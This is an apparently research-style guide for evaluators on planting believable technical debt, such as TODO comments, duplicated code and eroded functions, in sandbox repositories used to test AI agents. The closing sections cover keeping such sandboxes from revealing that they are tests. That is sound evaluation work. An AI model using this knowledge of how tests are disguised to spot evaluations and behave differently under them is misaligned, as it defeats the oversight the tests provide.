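Small edits are the safest to automate. *SmellCC* (2026) describes a tool that removes code smells. The tool's edits to dead code and commented-out code succeeded every time and passed every test. With the most difficult of the ten smells, it removed only 60.9% of cases, and only 72.4% of the edits were correct. Edits that affect many parts of a program are probably riskier when adding debt too, because they can go wrong in more ways.

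### Why planted smells can look different

*Data Preparation for Deep Learning based Code Smell Detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers on smell detectors. Of these, 27 used real smells, six used synthetic ones and three used both. Four warned that synthetic smells may differ from real ones, partly because real smells are often harder to identify. Velasco and colleagues add that researchers have not validated most automatically generated collections.

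Feature envy shows where the difference may come from. *A systematic literature review on the code smells datasets and validation mechanisms* (2023) describes creating this smell by moving a method out of the class where it belongs, so the known repair is to move it back. A natural case may develop over several years as a method uses more and more of another class's data, and developers can reasonably disagree about where the method belongs. The planted method is plainly in the wrong place, so it is useful for testing a detector but unconvincing as the result of a project's history.

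Researchers who plant bugs have tested realism more directly. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 13,407 real bug fixes and reversed them to get examples of correct code becoming faulty. They trained one model to write such changes directly and another to write instructions for a separate model to carry out. The instructions looked like ordinary requests and did not reveal that the change would cause a bug.

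Three software engineers then compared each synthetic bug with a real one from the same context and voted for the one they were more likely to encounter at work. They chose the synthetic bug in 55.9% of cases when the model wrote the change directly and in 61.2% when it used a description. When a model was asked only to rewrite a function, so that any bug was an accident, the best version of the method scored 51.8%. Asking a model to insert a bug deliberately did much worse.

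The engineers voted for the bug that seemed more likely, and a common kind of mistake can beat a genuine but unusual one, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that the synthetic bugs were more real than the real ones. The engineers also saw individual bugs rather than whole repositories. Still, the ranking suggests that a better way to plant debt is to find a commit that cleaned something up in a comparable project and apply its reverse to the sandbox. Lin and colleagues note that developers often mix refactoring with new features and bug fixes, so suitable commits may be hard to find.

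### Letting debt accumulate

The third method is to give agents a series of changing requirements and keep whatever code results. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) did this with 36 programs, which agents extended in three to eight steps each. At every step, the agent received a new specification and the code from the previous step but no record of the earlier conversation, so it was in much the same position as a developer who takes over from someone who has left.

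The researchers measured how much of a program's complexity was in its most complex functions. They gave each function *f* a weight

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC its number of source lines. "Erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 64-line function with a complexity of 12 and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 3. The large function weighs 12 × 8 = 96 and the others 3 × 4 = 12 each, so erosion is 96/216, or 44%. A second measure, "verbosity", is the share of lines that are clones or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

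Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last step, the function had 240 lines and handled seven options with nearly identical pairs of branches. This debt is believable because each addition was a reasonable response to a new requirement.

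The usual problem is that agents produce too much of it.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 473 open-source Python repositories | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Code from 15 models | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary instructions | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write. Even so, the last row shows that with better instructions, GPT-5.5's code was close to the human average for verbosity and below it for erosion, so an evaluator can adjust the amount of debt through the instructions.

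Agents also leave bugs. Even the best model passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the steps, so somebody has to repair the program before using it as a sandbox. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked agents to add features and kept the changes that broke an existing test. The resulting mix of bug types was closer to that in real projects than when agents inserted bugs on purpose. But the changes affected an average of 4.2 files and added about 416 lines, compared with 1.2 files and 6 lines for real bug fixes. Much of the excess is presumably the new feature. A history made up entirely of such commits would still look odd in a project that is supposed to be ten years old.

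None of these agents had a deadline that forced them to choose what to leave unfinished. An evaluator could simulate a deadline by ending a session early and having the next agent start from the half-finished work, but this is untested.

Keeping real debt is the best default, since the evaluator doesn't have to invent causes for it. Growing a program with agents suits a sandbox that is supposed to date from 2025 or later. Degrading code is most useful for adding a few items of debt to an otherwise convincing repository.

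### Predicting where a TODO belongs

*Automating TODO-missed Methods Detection and Patching* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2024) covers a narrow version of the placement problem. Developers sometimes mark a shortcut with a TODO but forget that the same shortcut exists elsewhere. The paper's tool, TDPatcher, looks for the places they missed.

The researchers started with the 10,000 most popular Python repositories on GitHub and found 6,855 groups of methods that shared the same TODO. They took the comment, the line below it and two lines on either side, and trained a model to turn each such block into a vector. Training minimised

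max(‖**h**(A) − **h**(P)‖ − ‖**h**(A) − **h**(N)‖ + ε, 0)

where A is a block with a TODO, P is another block with the same TODO, N is an unrelated block and **h** gives a block's vector. The result is zero once A is closer to P than to N by at least the margin ε. To search a project, the tool compares the marked block with every run of five lines and reports those with a similarity above 0.9.

In tests, TDPatcher had a precision of 84% and a recall of 77%. When the researchers removed a TODO from a method and had the tool predict where it belonged, its first choice was right 71% of the time and one of its first five was right 92.5% of the time. It did less well on 50 real repositories, where experts agreed with 26 of its 41 reports, rejected 10 and were unsure about five.

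An evaluator who has written one believable TODO could use such a tool to find other places for it. The tool can't suggest where to put the first one, because it needs an existing comment to compare with. It also failed on vague comments such as "TODO: complete this method", which could apply almost anywhere.

A check as crude as searching for an exact copy of the line below a TODO had a precision of 65%, which shows how closely these comments relate to the code under them. The evaluator should rewrite a planted TODO if it would make as much sense above any other line in the file.

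### A procedure

The table sets out a procedure that combines these methods. Several steps have support from experiments, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Choose real projects of the same language, kind, size and period | Inference from how widely rates vary |
| Measure their debt and read a sample of the results | Researchers have tested the tools, with mixed results |
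| Set a range for each kind of debt | Inference |
| Place each item where it has a cause | Inference, except that Gao and colleagues tested a tool for repeated TODOs |
| Run the program's tests | Lin and colleagues and Trivedi and Schmitt used tests to reject faulty edits |
| Measure the sandbox again with the same tools | Trivedi and Schmitt did this for SonarQube warnings |
| Compare sandbox and real code blind | Tested on bugs and transcripts, but not on debt |

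Five to ten reference projects should be enough to show how much the rates vary. The range for each kind of debt should include zero if some of the projects have none of it. About a third of the 10,000 Python repositories that Gao and colleagues examined had no commit that added a TODO.

Passing tests show only that the tested behaviour is unchanged. Before adding debt, the evaluator should check that the tests run the code that will change, and write new ones if they don't.

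In the blind comparison, a judge could see a folder from the sandbox next to one from a reference project and choose the one more likely to come from a working company. The evaluator should show each pair in both orders and repeat the test with the clean version of the sandbox. If the clean version wins 30% of its comparisons and the version with debt wins 38%, the debt has probably helped, provided there were enough comparisons to rule out chance. If both win 38%, the debt has added work for the agent without making the sandbox more convincing.

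Repeatedly adjusting a sandbox to one model's judgments can overfit it to that model. It is safer to reserve a second model, and ideally a few programmers, for the final comparison.

### Turning published rates into counts

Suppose the sandbox is a billing service with 20,000 lines of code, 150 files and 3,000 comments. The table applies the published rates from earlier sections to it. The last row uses Orlanski and colleagues' figures for human repositories, which average 19% with a spread of 11 percentage points either way.

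| Quantity | Published rate | Count in this service |
|---|---|---|
| Files with admitted debt | 2.4% to 31% of files | 4 to 46 |
| Admitted comments, by lines of code | 0.3 to 1 per 1,000 lines | 6 to 20 |
| Admitted comments, by all comments | 1.1% | 33 |
| Admitted comments, by filtered comments | 7.6% | 228 |
| Comments about workarounds | 8% to 11% of admitted comments | 0 to 25 |
| Duplicated lines | 5% to 20% | 1,000 to 4,000 |
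| Duplicated or wasteful lines | 8% to 30% | 1,600 to 6,000 |

The estimates for the number of comments that admit debt run from 6 to 228, but 228 is wrong because it applies the 7.6% rate to all of the service's comments. That rate applies only to comments left after filtering, which were about 14% of the comments in the ten Java projects. If the same share of this service's comments remained, there would be about 430, and 7.6% of those is 33 again.

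The gap between 33 and the estimates based on lines of code also arises because this service has 150 comments per thousand lines, whereas the ten Java projects had about 55. Published averages can't show whether the extra comments in a particular service include more admissions of debt or are mostly explanations.

An evaluator can use reference projects to decide how many TODO-style comments a sandbox repository should have. For example, the evaluator might find five billing or accounting services from the same period, with 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.9 such comments per thousand lines. In a 20,000-line repository, those rates would give 8, 14, 20, 24 and 38 comments. Any number in this range is defensible, and the evaluator chooses 20. At the published rates, about two of the 20 should concern workarounds.

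The same projects might have 6% to 11% duplicated lines when a single tool measures them all. In a service of this size, that would be 1,200 to 2,200 lines. If the sandbox has only 500, it needs at least 700 more. Nine pairs of duplicate 40-line functions would be enough if the tool counts both copies, because each pair adds 80 lines.

The counts also have to be consistent with each other. Twenty comments can't account for admitted debt in 46 files, even though both numbers are within the published ranges.

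### Building one item

One well-made item can provide several kinds of debt. This example continues the story of `tablepdf`, the invented library that loses the last row of every table. The item develops over four commits by different developers.

| Date | Commit message | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Fix missing last line on invoices | Adds an empty row and a comment to the invoice export |
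| June 2023 | Add credit notes | Copies the export function, including the workaround and its comment |
| September 2024 | Support tablepdf 2.4 | Adds the empty row only for older versions, in both functions |
| January 2025 | Require tablepdf 2.4 | Deletes the workaround from the invoice export only |

The code now looks like this:

```python
# invoices.py
def export_invoice(invoice, currency):
    rows = list(invoice.lines)
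    return tablepdf.render(rows, invoice.total, currency)

# credit_notes.py
def export_credit_note(note, currency):
    rows = list(note.lines)
    # tablepdf 2.3 loses the last row of every table, so give it
    # an empty one to lose. TODO: remove when we move to 2.4
    if tablepdf.VERSION < (2, 4):
        rows.append(EMPTY_LINE)
    return tablepdf.render(rows, note.total, currency)
```

The branch in the second function never runs, because the project requires version 2.4. The comment is obsolete, and the two functions are clones that have diverged. All of this follows from one library bug and one developer who forgot about the second copy.

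Real projects contain many duplicate or near-duplicate debt comments. Yasmin, Sheikhaei and Tian (2022), in *A First Look at Duplicate and Near-duplicate Self-admitted Technical Debt Comments*, searched the histories of five Apache projects with unusually many debt comments. They excluded auto-generated and one-word comments and found that 60% to 81% of the rest, depending on the project, had a duplicate or near-duplicate. They read 500 groups of matching comments, and in 484 of them every comment had the same cause. About nine in ten of those groups were in cloned code, although nearly half of these clones were only one to four lines long.

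Only 34% of the matching pairs appeared in a single commit, so the three-month gap before the second copy is realistic. In 21% of pairs, developers removed one comment and left the other, as they did here. But some pairs arose when a developer moved a file, so these figures include more than deliberate copying.

The September commit has to change both functions. If the developer had missed the credit notes in that commit, every credit note would have ended in a blank row after the upgrade, and the evaluator would have planted a bug instead of debt. To check for this, the evaluator can delete the dead branch and rerun the tests, which should pass with or without it.

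An agent may also look up the library, so the evaluator should choose a real one with a documented fault in the right version, or include an internal library and its changelog in the repository. Xavier and colleagues found that real teams often record debt in just one place, so the item doesn't also need an entry in the issue tracker.

### Common mistakes

Real code smells cluster, so debt shouldn't be spread evenly across a repository. The billing service's 20 comments could go into 20 different files, or 13% of the total. They could also go into eight files, or 5%, with six comments in one, four in another, three each in two more and one each in the remaining four. Both arrangements are within the published range, so a check of the averages won't reveal the difference. A program that places debt at random will spread it too thinly, and so will an agent told to add one item to every folder.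 Lin and colleagues produced exactly 42 cases for each repository, which makes sense for a benchmark, but such uniform counts would be strange inside a single project. The evaluator should compare both the total number of items and the number per file with the reference projects.

TODOs are likely to match no code when a model writes a batch of comments first and then looks for places to put them. It is better to start with a shortcut in the code and then write what its author would have needed to remember. To test this, the evaluator can remove a comment and ask another model where in the file it belongs. Some real comments are too vague to place, so a few failures are acceptable.

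Developers rarely write joke comments like "TODO ewwww", so several in one small service would suggest that whoever wrote them was trying to seem human. In Yasmin and colleagues' data, matching comments nearly always marked the same problem, so repeating "temporary hack, fix later" above five unrelated functions is less believable than repeating a long complaint above two copies of one function.

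Some stock phrases, such as "auto-generated method stub", are common because programming tools insert them. In the same five Apache projects, tools had inserted 29% of the tagged comments. In one project, Helix, the share was 60%. These phrases would be natural in a Java program whose developers used such a tool but out of place in most Python services.

Suppose an evaluator wants to see whether an agent will misuse a script that anyone can edit. The evaluator adds "TODO: restrict access before launch" above the script and leaves the rest of the repository's 150 files clean. The comment is believable by itself, but as the only sign of debt in the repository, it draws the agent's attention to the test.

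*SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a similar problem with planted bugs. The faulty line is often close to the check that fails, and the task description often reveals the cause. In real projects, a fault may arise from how several distant modules interact, and users report only what they saw.

The evaluator should put most of the debt away from the test, including in files the agent will probably read on the way. Some should stay near the test, because developers often work in the messiest files. To check whether the debt reveals the test before running it, the evaluator can remove the script and its comment, show a judge the rest of the repository, and ask which file somebody has prepared for an experiment. If the judge picks the right file much more often than chance, the evaluator still needs to revise the debt around it.
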